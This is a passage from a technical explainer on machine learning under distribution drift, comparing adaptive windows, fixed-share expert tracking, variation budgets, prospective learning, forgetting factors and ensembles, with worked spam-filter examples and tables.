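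The "best window" is the one with the best guarantee, which depends on the largest gap between the current distribution and any other in the window. Under steady drift, the algorithm achieves the agnostic rate (dΔ)^(1/3) without knowing Δ. It does better when the changes cancel out instead of adding up. In Mazzetto and Upfal's example of such drift, with Δ = 0.001 and a million examples, the adaptive window guarantees an excess error of about 0.24 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent for a window based on Δ, ignoring constants. They proved that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

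### A worked example

Constants matter a great deal in practice. For example, suppose a filter's error rate jumps from 0.2 to 0.5. With 1/√r as the noise term, the threshold is 4/√r. The table uses expected values in place of averages and shows the comparisons that include data from before the jump, for one jump 30,000 examples ago in a long stream and one jump 300 examples ago in a stream of 4,096.

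| Age of jump | r | Average, last r | Average, last 2r | Difference | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 16,384 | 0.500 | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.031 | double |
| 30,000 | 32,768 | 0.475 | 0.337 | 0.137 | 0.022 | stop |
| 300 | 256 | 0.500 | 0.376 | 0.124 | 0.250 | double |
| 300 | 512 | 0.376 | 0.288 | 0.088 | 0.177 | double |
| 300 | 1,024 | 0.288 | 0.244 | 0.044 | 0.125 | double |
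| 300 | 2,048 | 0.244 | 0.222 | 0.022 | 0.088 | double, then out of data |

After the old jump, the algorithm stops at 32,768 examples and estimates the error rate at about 0.475, close to the true 0.5. After the recent jump, it uses the whole stream and estimates about 0.22. The last 256 examples alone would have given 0.5, give or take 0.03.

Both results are consistent with the theorem. The first estimate is off by 0.025, which is 4.4 times the noise term of a window that reaches back exactly to the jump. The second is off by 0.28, which is 4.8 times the noise term of the corresponding window. An error four or five times the noise term does little harm when that term is 0.006, but it ruins the estimate when the term is 0.06. The guarantee is therefore weakest just after a change, when there is little new data.

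With this threshold, a jump of 0.3 has to be about 850 examples old before it makes the algorithm stop. The noise term in the actual proof is larger because it has to hold at every doubling at once. For a single filter and 95 per cent confidence, it is about 4/√r, so the jump has to be about 14,000 examples old. Training a whole class needs even more data. If S(r) is √(d/r) with d = 10, the term 21 · S(r) stays above 10 per cent until the window holds 441,000 examples, even without drift.

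### ADWIN and the direct comparison of old and new

An older method reacts faster in this example. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced ADWIN, which keeps a window of recent values, such as a filter's errors, and tries to split it into an older part of n₀ values and a newer part of n₁. It drops the oldest values as long as some split gives two averages that differ by at least

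ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

If the expected value has not changed within the window, the probability that ADWIN cuts the window at a given step is at most δ. If the expected values of two parts of the window differ by more than 2ε, ADWIN cuts off the older part with probability at least 1 − δ. The drift-detection library Menelaus sets δ to 0.002 by default. The limit on false cuts applies to each step separately, so at this setting it allows up to 20 false cuts on average over 10,000 steps.

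For the jump 300 examples ago, ε is about 0.17 at the true split, well below the difference of 0.3. If all averages equal their expected values, ADWIN drops old data until about 400 examples remain, and its estimate is about 0.42 instead of 0.22. It does better because it tries every split and compares old data with new. The doubling algorithm compares new data with a mixture of new and old, which reduces the measured difference by at least half. But Bifet and Gavaldà's guarantee concerns false and missed window cuts when tracking one average, whereas Mazzetto and Upfal bound the error of a classifier chosen from a whole class.

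### Counting mistakes when some rule is always right

In the realisable setting, a learner can choose the window by counting mistakes. In the earlier example with d = 10 and Δ = 0.00001, the current rule contradicted only about 5 of the last 1,000 labels. Hanneke and colleagues use a low mistake count like this as a sign that the window is not too long. Their learner takes the longest window on which some classifier in the class makes at most K(d · log(m/d) + log(1/δ)) mistakes, where m is the number of examples in the window and K is a constant. The same classifier must also meet the limit for every shorter window of recent examples, so its mistakes cannot be concentrated in the newest data.

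The resulting error is within a constant factor of the best balance between average drift and the term d · log(m/d)/m, for any sequence of drift rates, including one with occasional large jumps. The constant is again large. The proof takes K to be at least 145, so for d = 10 the permitted number of mistakes exceeds the number of examples until the window holds about 10,000 examples. The method also assumes that the distribution of inputs never changes. It cannot work in the agnostic setting, where even the best classifier makes mistakes at a steady rate, so a long window exceeds the limit even without drift.

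### Choosing between models as well as windows

Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compute how far each window's average differs from those of all shorter windows, beyond what chance would explain. They add the noise term and pick the window length with the smallest sum. They estimate the noise from the data, so a model whose errors vary little gets a smaller noise term. The guarantee matches that of the best window up to a logarithmic factor. *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2023) uses a similar idea, pooling old data with new unless a test finds that the change between them is harmful.

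Han and colleagues choose between two models by applying their method to the difference between the models' losses. If a change raises both models' losses equally, the difference stays the same and old data remain useful. Tobias Brock and Thomas Nagler show why this matters in *Beyond Discrepancy* (2026, not the 2024 paper of the same name), using a linear regression in which only the amount of noise changes. The best predictor stays the same, so the learner should use its entire history. But every predictor's loss changes by the same amount, and the discrepancy grows with that change, so a window chosen by discrepancy would discard useful data. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm has this weakness because its test for regression compares raw squared losses.

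Han and colleagues compared their adaptive method with fixed windows of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 periods. The weekly share of deep-learning papers among new machine-learning preprints drifted slowly, and the best fixed window was 64 weeks, with a mean squared error of 0.0017 against 0.0024 for the adaptive method. Apartment prices in Dubai moved abruptly, and the best fixed window was 4 months, with an error of 0.069 against 0.071. A 64-month window did much worse on the apartment prices, with an error of 0.091. The adaptive method was close to the best fixed window on both datasets but did not beat it on either. A fixed window of 16 periods happened to match the adaptive method on both, though nobody could have known that beforehand.

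Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, chose the window and the class of models together. They forecast the returns of 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016 and measured the fraction of squared returns that the forecasts explained. Their method scored 0.049, which is 14 per cent better than the best fixed window. In the 1990 recession it scored 0.027, while the shortest fixed window scored 0.009 and the longer ones did worse than forecasting zero. In the 2008 crisis it was only slightly ahead of the best long window, with 0.041 against 0.039.

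### Doing without a window

Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, do not use a window. Their simplest version uses Haar wavelets, which rewrite a sequence as its overall average plus differences between neighbouring blocks. For a filter's errors on its last 4,096 examples, only 12 of these differences affect the estimate of the current error rate: the newest 2,048 examples against the 2,048 before them, the newest 1,024 against the 1,024 before them, and so on down to single examples. The method sets differences below a threshold to zero, because they could be chance, and shrinks the rest by that threshold. It then reassembles the sequence and takes the last value as the estimate.

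Baby and colleagues proved that the wavelet method matches Mazzetto and Upfal's guarantee up to logarithmic factors. It needs only one search for the best classifier, while the doubling algorithm needs about log n searches for n examples. In the worked example, with a failure probability of 10 per cent, the wavelet method's threshold for comparing the newest r examples with the previous r is about 4.2/√r, compared with 8/√r for the doubling algorithm on the same scale. The wavelet method would still narrowly miss the jump 300 examples ago, because the newest 512 examples differ from the previous 512 by 0.176 and the threshold is 0.186.

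Other wavelets can represent slopes and curves, so the learner need not treat a steady trend as noise or discard data because of it. Baby and colleagues tested Haar wavelets and a smoother kind, DB8, on two artificial signals of 500 points. One signal jumps between 0 and 1 according to coin tosses, and the other, called Doppler, is a wave whose smoothness varies. They added random noise at several levels, including up to 0.2 and up to 1 in either direction. The table gives the mean squared errors.

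| Signal | Noise | Noise level known? | Mazzetto and Upfal | Han and colleagues | Haar | DB8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 0.2 | yes | 0.205 | – | 0.094 | 0.066 |
| Coin tosses | 1 | yes | 0.214 | – | 0.174 | 0.212 |
| Coin tosses | 0.2 | no | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.243 | 0.188 |
| Coin tosses | 1 | no | 0.219 | 0.211 | 0.289 | 0.307 |
| Doppler | 0.2 | yes | 0.511 | – | 0.068 | 0.007 |
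| Doppler | 1 | yes | 0.508 | – | 0.155 | 0.129 |
| Doppler | 0.2 | no | 0.512 | 0.384 | 0.053 | 0.020 |
| Doppler | 1 | no | 0.514 | 0.407 | 0.088 | 0.129 |

The wavelets do far better on the wave. On the coin tosses, their advantage mostly disappears when they have to estimate the noise level. The doubling algorithm's error hardly changes when the noise grows fivefold, so most of that error must come from stale data. This fits the worked example, because Baby and colleagues ran the algorithm with the constants from its theory, and 500 points are too few for thresholds that large. The experiment is stronger evidence against those constants than against adaptive windows in general.

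Baby and colleagues used each method to pick one of ten models every month on the Dubai prices. With 1 per cent of the data reserved for comparing models, the error was 0.0722 for Haar wavelets and 0.0790 for Han and colleagues' method. With 5 per cent reserved, Han and colleagues' method had the lower error, at 0.0719 compared with 0.0736 for Haar wavelets.

### What the methods still assume

Mazzetto and Upfal's theorem requires no prior knowledge of the drift, but it assumes that the examples are independent. The noise term shrinks like 1/√r only if each example adds new information. Suppose spam arrives in batches of 100 near-identical messages, and a filter gets either the whole batch right or the whole batch wrong. The standard deviation of its average error is then ten times what it would be for the same number of independent messages. If the error rate is a constant 20 per cent, each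 comparison in the worked example has about a 16 per cent chance of stopping the algorithm, even though nothing has drifted.

Hanneke and Yang allow dependence that fades with time. Their learner trains on every kth example, far enough apart to be nearly independent, but setting k and the window requires knowing how quickly the dependence fades and how fast the total drift grows. *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (2026) chooses a window for prediction intervals from dependent data and proves that the choice does nearly as well as the best window, but it assumes local stationarity, meaning that the process changes little over short stretches. Some such assumption is hard to avoid when there is only one dependent sequence. As *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* points out, the standard conditions for averages over time to converge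 usually guarantee convergence only over an infinite horizon, and a drifting stream does not stay the same for that long. Capponi and colleagues acknowledge that stock returns are dependent, but assume independence to keep the analysis manageable.

The class must also have a bounded VC dimension, and the learner has to know the bound to compute the noise term. With an unlimited class, some classifier would fit the newer half of any window and fail on the older half, so the comparison could not show whether drift had occurred.

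The theorem bounds the error on the distribution of the latest labelled example, but the learner has to predict the next one. If the distribution changes by at most Δ between the two, this adds at most Δ to the risk. Without a limit on that change, the two-futures argument applies whichever window the learner chooses.

The bound holds up to the latest example however fast the distribution changes, but it may be too weak to use. Suppose a coin toss before each message decides whether to reverse the rule. Any window of more than a few examples then almost certainly contains a distribution as far as possible from the current one, and a shorter window has a noise term near 1, so the theorem's upper bound on the error is above 100 per cent. Even with a steady drift of 1 per cent per message and d = 10, (dΔ)^(1/3) is 46 per cent before any constants.

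An adaptive window also has to be a single stretch that ends in the present. To learn from last December's parcel scams, a spam filter's window would have to include all the mail since then, and the comparisons would usually stop the window from reaching back that far. Han and colleagues leave two tasks to future work: finding seasonal patterns automatically and using older data that match the present.

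## What if change comes in jumps, has a limited total or follows a pattern?

A cap on the change per round suits a sensor that slowly wears out, but not a mailbox in which nothing changes for months until a new spam campaign starts overnight. A theorist can instead limit the number of jumps, limit the total change over the whole stream, or assume that the change follows a pattern. If there are few jumps or the total change is small, a learner can keep its average error close to that of the best changing sequence of predictors. If the change follows a pattern, the learner can predict well even when the rule changes every round, but it can do worse than chance if the pattern breaks.

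### A small number of jumps

Hedge, which weights the predictors on a list by their past mistakes, performs poorly when the distribution jumps. In the earlier example, where filter A was right on the first 5,000 messages and filter B on the next 5,000, Hedge made about 5,000 mistakes.

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, proposed a small change to such algorithms, now called fixed share. Each round has two steps:

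1. The algorithm updates the weights as Hedge does, with learning rate η, and rescales them so that they add up to 1.
2. Every predictor gives up a fraction α of its weight, and the algorithm divides the collected weight equally among all N predictors.

A predictor with weight w after step 1 has weight (1 − α)w + α/N after step 2, so no weight can fall below α/N. In the example, the best settings for a single jump are about η = 0.096 and α = 0.0001. With these settings, filter B still has about 0.05 per cent of the weight at the halfway point, and it overtakes A about 70 messages later. Fixed share makes about 85 mistakes on average over the whole stream, compared with Hedge's 5,000.

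The natural comparator is now a sequence of predictors that switches k times. Let L be the learner's expected number of mistakes and L* the number made by the best such sequence. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, prove a bound which, with the best η and with α = k/(T − 1), becomes

L − L* ≤ √( (T/2) · [ (k + 1) ln N + (T − 1) · h(k/(T − 1)) ] ),

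where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). With k = 0 this is Hedge's own bound. For ten predictors and 10,000 rounds, it gives the following figures.

| Switches | Extra mistakes, at most | Average excess loss, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 107 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 533 | 5.3% |
| 100 | 1,991 | 19.9% |
| 1,000 | 5,271 | 52.7% |

The last row is useless, because guessing each label at random gives an error of only 50 per cent.

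The bound grows with k because more switches allow more sequences of predictors. Abernethy (2013), in the lecture *Fixed Share Forecaster*, explains this by running Hedge on these sequences instead of on single predictors. A list of every possible sequence has N^T entries, and Hedge's bound is then about 10,700 extra mistakes in 10,000 rounds. Hedge learns nothing from such a list. Every sequence of past predictors is followed equally often by each predictor, so all predictors have the same total weight in every round.

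If the list contains only the sequences with five switches, it has about 5 × 10^23 entries, and Hedge's bound is 522. No computer could store that many weights. Fixed share stores only ten, yet it makes the same predictions as Hedge would on the full list of sequences with more starting weight on those with fewer switches. Its bound of 533 is almost as good. A learner that knew the dates of the five jumps and restarted Hedge at each one would have a bound of about 263 if the jumps were evenly spaced, so roughly half of the 533 comes from not knowing when the jumps will come.

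The excess loss is much smaller for some other loss functions. Under logarithmic loss, a forecast that gave probability p to what happened has a loss of −ln p. Herbster and Warmuth's bound on the excess then grows only like k log N + k log(T/k), without the factor √T. For five switches among ten predictors in 10,000 rounds, a later version of the bound is about 56 in total, or 0.006 per round.

In *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret* (2016), Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues trace the result to the fact that fixed share does almost as well on any stretch of the stream as the best predictor for that stretch. Adding up these guarantees over the stretches between jumps gives the bound for k switches. They also studied a method that starts a new copy of a Hedge-like algorithm every round and combines the copies' predictions. For the loss they consider, a generalisation of logarithmic loss, this method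 makes exactly the same predictions as fixed share. They proved that, whatever guarantees an algorithm has over all stretches, some version of fixed share has guarantees at least as good.

The comparator can also change gradually. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues let it be a mixture of predictors and replace the number of switches with the path length, the sum of the total variation distances between successive mixtures. A comparator that shifts all its weight from predictor A to predictor B over 1,000 messages has a path length of 1, the same as one that switches in a single step, so the same bound applies to both.

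### A limited total

A learner's dynamic regret is its total loss minus that of a comparator that may change over time. A bound on path length limits how far the comparator moves. A variation budget V instead caps the sum of the data distribution's changes from one round to the next. One can measure each change by total variation distance or, as below, by the largest change in any predictor's risk, which never exceeds the total variation distance. *Learning under Distributional Drift* (Zaichyk, 2025) credits variation budgets to 2015 work by Omar Besbes, Yonatan Gur and Assaf Zeevi.

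The two quantities can differ greatly. Suppose two filters have error rates of 20 and 20.1 per cent and swap places every round. The best sequence switches 9,999 times in 10,000 rounds, but V is only about 10, and a learner that never switches has an average error rate only 0.05 percentage points above that of the best sequence. If instead the error rates of all filters rise or fall together by 30 percentage points every round, V is about 3,000, but the best filter never changes and plain Hedge is enough.

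Besbes, Gur and Zeevi's remedy is to restart an ordinary learner at regular intervals, as Crammer and colleagues do for a slowly moving rule. If the learner is Hedge and each block has m rounds, there are two sources of error:

1. Within a block, Hedge makes at most √(ln N/(2m)) more mistakes per round on average than any fixed predictor.
2. The fixed predictor can become outdated. Take the best one in the block's first round, and suppose that the changes within the block add up to v. Its risk can rise by v while another predictor's falls by v, so it is never more than 2v worse than the best. Over the block this costs at most 2mv, and over all blocks at most 2mV, which is 2mV/T per round.

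Leaving out constants and the factor ln N,

average excess ≤ 1/√m + mV/T.

The two terms are equal at m = (T/V)^(2/3), where each is (V/T)^(1/3). Multiplying by T gives a dynamic regret of order V^(1/3) · T^(2/3). For V = 10 and T = 10,000, the blocks have 100 rounds and the average excess is about 0.1. With the constants included and ten predictors, the bound is lowest for blocks of about 42 rounds, where it is 0.25.

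A cap of Δ per round implies V ≤ ΔT, so the restart bound covers steady drift as a special case, with the same cube root as the agnostic sliding window. It also covers the earlier example of a single change of 0.3, for which the bounded-rate formula gave an error above 100 per cent. With V = 0.3 and 10,000 rounds, (V/T)^(1/3) is about 3 per cent. However, this is only an average over the stream, whereas the sliding-window bound held in every round. A learner with a variation budget can be badly wrong just after a jump.

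If V grows in proportion to T, the bound does not fall as the stream gets longer. With V = T/10, it stays at 46 per cent before constant factors are included. The source that tosses a coin each round to choose between two opposite rules has a V of about T/2, and it makes every learner wrong half the time.

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi also proved that the order V^(1/3) · T^(2/3) is the best possible in the worst case. A source that produces 10,000 messages in blocks of 100 shows why. At the start of each block, a coin toss sets the probability of spam to 55 or 45 per cent. The only filters are "flag everything" and "flag nothing". Each filter's risk changes by at most 0.1 between blocks, so V is just under 10.

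Even a learner that knows where the blocks begin has to work out from the labels which filter is better. After 25 labels, the majority points to the wrong filter about 31 per cent of the time, and by the end of the block about 16 per cent. Over the whole block, the learner uses the wrong filter for about 26 per cent of messages. The wrong filter is 10 percentage points more likely to make a mistake, so every learner has an average excess error of at least about 2.6 percentage points. In general, a difference of about 1/√m between two filters is hard to detect within m rounds, and a budget of V allows a new difference of that size every m = (T/V)^(2/3) rounds.

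Choosing the block length requires knowing V, but other methods avoid this. A learner with low regret on every stretch does almost as well as one that restarts at the best interval, whatever that interval is. Adamskiy and colleagues report that Haipeng Luo and Robert Schapire built such a learner in 2015, a version of Hedge with no parameters to set.

Mazzetto and Upfal's 2023 adaptive window doesn't need V either. Its error in each round is within a constant factor of the smallest possible sum of √(d/r) and the change during the last r rounds. Each change counts in at most r windows, so the average error is at most a constant times (√(d/r) + rV/T) for every r. With the best r, this bound is (dV/T)^(1/3), up to constants and logarithms, if the examples are independent.

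Measuring how well a learner is doing is much easier than learning. Zaichyk compares a learner's average loss over T rounds with its average risk one step later, after the distribution has moved. The gap is at most about 1/√T + C/T, where C is a limit on the distribution's total movement. With T = 10,000 and C = 10, this is about 1 per cent plus 0.1 per cent, ignoring constants. The movement adds so little because each prediction has to carry over by only one round. C also includes movement that the learner causes, as when a recommender system changes what its users like.

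### Change that follows a pattern

Neither limit covers a rule that changes all the time, even if the change is easy to predict. Suppose that in odd rounds messages with a link are spam and all others are legitimate, and that in even rounds the labels are reversed. A learner with a sliding window picks whichever of these two rules fits more of the examples in the window. If the window has an odd length, that is the rule from the latest round, which is reversed in the next round, so the learner is wrong every time. If the length is even, the two rules tie and the learner has to guess.

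Fixed share and restarts offer no useful guarantee for this stream, because k and V are both T − 1. But if the learner assumes that the rules alternate, one label is enough to predict all the others.

The learner does not need to know the exact pattern. With two filters, a list of 2,046 sequences includes every pattern with a period of at most ten rounds. Hedge, run on this list, makes at most 195 more mistakes in 10,000 rounds than the best pattern, or about 2 per cent of rounds. If the period can be up to 1,000 rounds, the bound rises to 19 per cent.

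Peter Bartlett, Shai Ben-David and Sanjeev Kulkarni developed this approach in the 1990s. Their method learns the whole sequence of rules, choosing it from a class of permitted sequences. A law of motion can define this class. In the earlier example, a line turned 1.8 degrees each round, in a direction chosen by coin toss. If the line instead always turns the same way at the same speed, its starting angle and speed determine every later position.

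Suppose there are 1,000 possible starting angles and ten million possible speeds, which gives ten billion sequences. A learner can predict each label by a majority vote of the sequences that fit all the labels so far. Every mistake eliminates at least half of them, so the learner makes at most 33 mistakes, however long the stream. By contrast, a learner that receives the line's exact position after every round but assumes the line will stay there makes about 100 mistakes in every 10,000 rounds.

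Assuming that changes are seasonal or that concepts recur is stronger than allowing arbitrary jumps but weaker than specifying exactly how the distribution changes. Suppose there are 1,000 filters and the best one changes 100 times in 10,000 messages. To see how much each further assumption helps, we can count the sequences of filters it permits and apply Hedge's bound to those sequences.

| Assumption | Average excess loss, at most |
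|---|---|
| Jumps at any time, to any filter | 25.0% |
| Jumps at any time, among three unknown filters | 18.0% |
| Jumps on known dates, among three unknown filters | 6.7% |
| Jumps on known dates, in a fixed cycle of three unknown filters | 3.2% |

Knowing the dates helps most, so a calendar is very useful to a learner facing seasonal change. Without one, a learner can still look for old data that resemble the present. Du (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Online Learning for Concept Drift Adaptation*, keeps a buffer of past examples and, at every step, trains a small neural network on the new example and its nearest neighbours in the buffer. This raised final accuracy from 83.3 to 84.5 per cent on a stream of electricity prices and from 68.6 to 73.9 per cent on a stream of electricity consumption. It made no real difference for airline delays.

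Recurrence may not explain these gains. Du compared the method only with a network that trains on each new example alone, so some of the improvement could come from the extra training. The method also assumes that similar inputs have similar labels whenever they occur, but on the alternating stream, half of a message's nearest neighbours would have the wrong label.

### Prospective learning

De Silva and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that some sequences of tasks are learnable only if the learner allows for a changing distribution. In their 2024 paper, De Silva and colleagues proved this for a source like the alternating one. If the labels reverse for only one of three equally common inputs, the best predictor that ignores the time beats chance but is still wrong on a sixth of all examples. (The printed proof gives a third, because it adds the errors of odd and even rounds where it should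 average them.)

Prospective learning is an alternative in which the learner chooses a sequence of predictors, one for each future round. The goal is a low average loss over the entire future, and the learner picks the sequence that did best on past data. In practice, this means training an ordinary model with time as an extra input.

They proved that the learner's risk approaches the lowest achievable risk under two conditions. First, the class of sequences must grow to include nearly optimal ones. Second, for every sequence in the class, the average loss so far must approach the average loss in the future. The second condition is the assumption about change, and it rules out a source that follows a pattern for years and then permanently stops following it.

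Sources that repeat with a fixed period satisfy both conditions if suitable predictors exist for each phase. The learner doesn't need to know the period as long as it is bounded, but a longer period requires more data. With one example a day and a weekly cycle, the problem splits into seven, one for each day of the week, and each has a seventh of the examples. De Silva and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed grows at most in proportion to the period.

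In one experiment, the label of a number was its sign for 20 rounds, then the opposite for the next 20, and kept switching every 20 rounds. Two other experiments, one with images of handwritten digits and one with images of everyday objects, cycled through four sets of classes, changing every 10 rounds. Prospective learning's error fell from a chance level of 50 per cent to about zero on the numbers, and dropped steeply on the images, where the chance level was 74 per cent. Three methods that ignore the time did far worse, including one that trained on all past data.

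The setup of the comparison favours prospective learning in two ways. First, the other methods had to use one fixed predictor for the whole future, although in practice they would keep updating. Second, De Silva and colleagues encoded time as sine and cosine waves with periods of 2, 4, 6 and so on, which suits a source that repeats every 40 rounds.

Bai, Shuai and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective Learning in Retrospect*, tested how much this choice matters on two sources, one that reversed its labels every 10 rounds and one whose decision boundary moved steadily in one direction. A neural network that received the time as waves did best on the first source, and one that received it as powers (t, t² and so on) did best on the second. Each did poorly on the other source. Giving a model the time is therefore not enough, because the form of the input contains an assumption about the pattern.

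They also found that a network that could revisit its data needed about 250 examples to learn the repeating pattern, while one that saw each example only once needed nearly ten times as many. Decision trees with a time input learned faster than the neural networks.

*Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Learning with Control* (Bai, Acharyya and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to learners whose actions affect what they observe. In the paper's test, an agent moves along a track of seven cells with two food patches three cells apart. The patches refill in turn on a fixed schedule and the food then decays, so the agent has to set off for the other patch before food appears there. Standard reinforcement-learning methods, which learn from rewards, took orders of magnitude longer to learn this, even when given the time as an input. The proof applies only in the limit of unlimited data,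 and nobody has yet shown how fast the method learns in general.

### When the pattern breaks

Assuming a pattern that isn't there wastes data. If a learner trains a separate predictor for each day of the week but the days are actually alike, each predictor uses only a seventh of the data it could have used. In the agnostic setting, this makes its statistical error √7 (about 2.6) times as large.

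A pattern that holds for a long time and then fails is more dangerous. Suppose the alternating source uses the same rule twice in a row and then continues to alternate. A learner that predicts from whether the round is odd or even is now wrong on every message, while one that ignores the time is wrong on only half. If the learner weighs all its past data equally, a longer record of success makes it slower to recover. After 5,000 correct predictions, Hedge would need about 5,000 more messages to switch to the opposite alternation.

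Fixed share can limit this damage if its list contains patterns instead of single filters. Four patterns are enough here: always using the first filter, always using the second, and alternating between them starting with either one. With one break in 10,000 rounds, fixed share makes at most about 255 mistakes on average, or about 2.5 per cent of rounds. The learner then only has to assume that breaks are rare.

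## What do forgetting and ensembles assume, and how do they compare on real streams?

Fixed share moves weight between predictors that already exist. A learner that trains its predictors on the stream also needs a rule for how much old data should count. One approach gives each example a weight that shrinks with age, which assumes that data lose relevance at one steady rate. Another keeps an ensemble, a group of models that vote, and favours the members that have been accurate lately. This assumes that some member suits the current data and that recent accuracy predicts accuracy in the next round. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) tested 22 methods on 11 real or partly real streams. An ensemble did best overall, but an ordinary model retrained on all past data did nearly as well.

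### Weights that shrink with age

A learner with a forgetting factor γ, a number below 1, multiplies the weight of every old example by γ each round. With γ = 0.999, the newest example has a weight of 1 and an example from 1,000 rounds ago has a weight of 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. On a long stream, the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 1,000, and the weighted mean age of the examples is also about 1,000 rounds.

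Suppose spammers changed tactics 1,000 rounds ago. With this forgetting factor, examples from before the change still hold 37 per cent of the total weight, whereas a sliding window of 1,000 no longer contains any. A window of 2,000 is a closer match, because its examples have the same mean age and it averages out chance equally well. Forgetting and the 2,000-round window therefore have about the same drift error and statistical error under slow, steady drift, but they differ after a jump, as the table shows.

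| Rounds since the change | Old data's share, γ = 0.999 | Window of 1,000 | Window of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| 500 | 61% | 50% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0% | 0% |

For about the first 1,600 rounds, the forgetting factor leaves less weight on old data than the window of 2,000 does. After that it leaves more, and that weight never quite reaches zero.

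Forgetting factors are popular partly because they need little memory. To update a discounted total, the learner multiplies the old total by a factor such as 0.999 and adds the new value. With a sliding window, the learner has to store every example in the window so that it can subtract each one's value when it drops out.

### One steady rate

The ratio between the weights of two successive examples is the same however old they are. These weights make sense if a break is equally unlikely in every round. Suppose an unrelated rule replaces the current one with probability 0.1 per cent in each round. The probability that an example from *a* rounds ago still follows the current rule is then 0.999^*a*, which is its weight.

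Many streams do not behave like this. Last December's parcel scams become more relevant this December, although they are older than the mail from June. A single forgetting factor also applies to every kind of input, even if bank scams change weekly while mail from an employer stays the same for years. And when a break happens, all the older examples lose their relevance at once, but their weights still shrink by only 0.1 per cent a round.

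Forgetting also makes estimates less accurate when nothing changes. Because the total weight never exceeds 1,000, the statistical error never falls below that of an ordinary average over about 2,000 examples. If a filter errs on 20 per cent of messages, the discounted estimate of its error rate keeps varying by about 0.9 percentage points, however many messages arrive. An ordinary average over a million messages would vary by 0.04 points. *CRPS Learning* (2021), on combining probability forecasts, warns for this reason that a method with exponential forgetting cannot be expected to keep its long-run guarantees.

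### A constant learning rate also forgets

Many learners forget in this way without an explicit forgetting factor. Online gradient descent moves a model's parameters after each example, in the direction that would have lowered the loss on that example. The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

Suppose the model is a single number θ, an estimate of the share of messages that are spam. The label y is 1 for spam and 0 otherwise, and the loss is ½(θ − y)². The slope of this loss is θ − y, so the update is

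new θ = θ − η(θ − y) = (1 − η)θ + ηy.

With a constant learning rate η, each update multiplies the influence of earlier labels by 1 − η. A label that is *a* rounds old therefore has weight η(1 − η)^a in the current estimate. A learning rate of 0.001 gives the same relative weights as a forgetting factor of 0.999.

Yuan and Lamperski (2019), in *Trading-Off Static and Dynamic Regret in Online Least-Squares and Beyond*, show that for this loss, fitting the discounted data from scratch in every round is exactly the same as gradient descent with a learning rate of (1 − γ)/(1 − γ^t) in round t. For γ = 0.999, the rate starts at 1, falls to 0.0016 by round 1,000 and then settles at 0.001. With a rate of 1/t, the estimate would be the plain average of all labels and the learner would forget nothing, so stopping the rate from falling amounts to choosing to forget older labels.

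For other convex losses, the old examples' weights need not follow this formula, but a constant learning rate still suits a discounted goal. In *Discounted Adaptive Online Learning*, Zhang, Bombara and Yang (2024) study discounted regret, which is the learner's loss minus that of the best fixed predictor, with older losses counting less. They report that gradient descent with the right constant learning rate has the best possible worst-case bound, up to a constant factor. With a discount factor of 0.999, the bound on average excess loss is about 2.2 per cent of the largest possible loss range, ignoring constant factors. This is 1/√2,000, the chance variation expected from 2,000 examples.

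As with ordinary regret, the bound is useful only if some fixed predictor does well on the data, here the discounted past. Zhang and colleagues also treat the forgetting factor as given. *Discounted Online Convex Optimization* (Yang, Yang and Zhang, 2025) partly addresses this limitation by running several copies of gradient descent, each tuned to a different factor, and combining their outputs. The combined method matches the best bound for every factor in a range at once, up to an extra √(log T).

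How much a badly chosen factor can cost follows from Yuan and Lamperski's analysis of squared error and similarly curved losses. Let V be the total distance that the comparator's parameters move over T rounds. Leaving out constants and a small logarithmic term, the dynamic regret is at most

T(1 − γ) + V/(1 − γ).

The first term comes from using too little data and the second from reacting late. They are equal when 1 − γ = √(V/T). For V = 1 and T = 10,000, the best factor is 0.99 and the bound is 200. With a factor of 0.999, the first term falls from 100 to 10, but the second rises from 100 to 1,000. If V were 0.01, the best factor would be 0.999 and the bound would be 20.

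Gradient descent forgets its starting point as well as its data. In the spam example, the initial value of θ has only 0.7 per cent of the weight after 5,000 rounds. Zhang and colleagues consider this wasteful when the starting point contains lasting knowledge, such as the laws of physics in a model of how a drone moves. Their algorithm gradually forgets the data but always pulls θ back towards its starting point. This helps only if the starting point stays relevant, so the algorithm replaces part of the assumption about recent data with one about prior knowledge.

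### What ensembles do when accuracy falls

Unlike a forgetting factor, which works the same way whether predictions are going well or badly, an ensemble can react to mistakes. According to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), ensembles for drifting data commonly train a new member on current data, weight all members by their performance on those data and remove those with the lowest weights. The review reports that they are highly accurate under gradual drift but use a lot of computation and memory. Ensembles differ mainly in how they treat a member that starts to fail.

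Dynamic Weighted Majority, or DWM, reduces the member's vote and eventually deletes it. Kolter and Maloof (2007), in *Dynamic Weighted Majority*, describe these steps for each labelled example:

1. Every member predicts, and the label with the greater total weight wins.
2. DWM halves the weight of each member that was wrong, then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1.
3. It deletes members whose weight has fallen below 0.01.
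4. If the ensemble's own prediction was wrong, it adds an untrained member with a weight of 1.
5. It trains every member on the new example.

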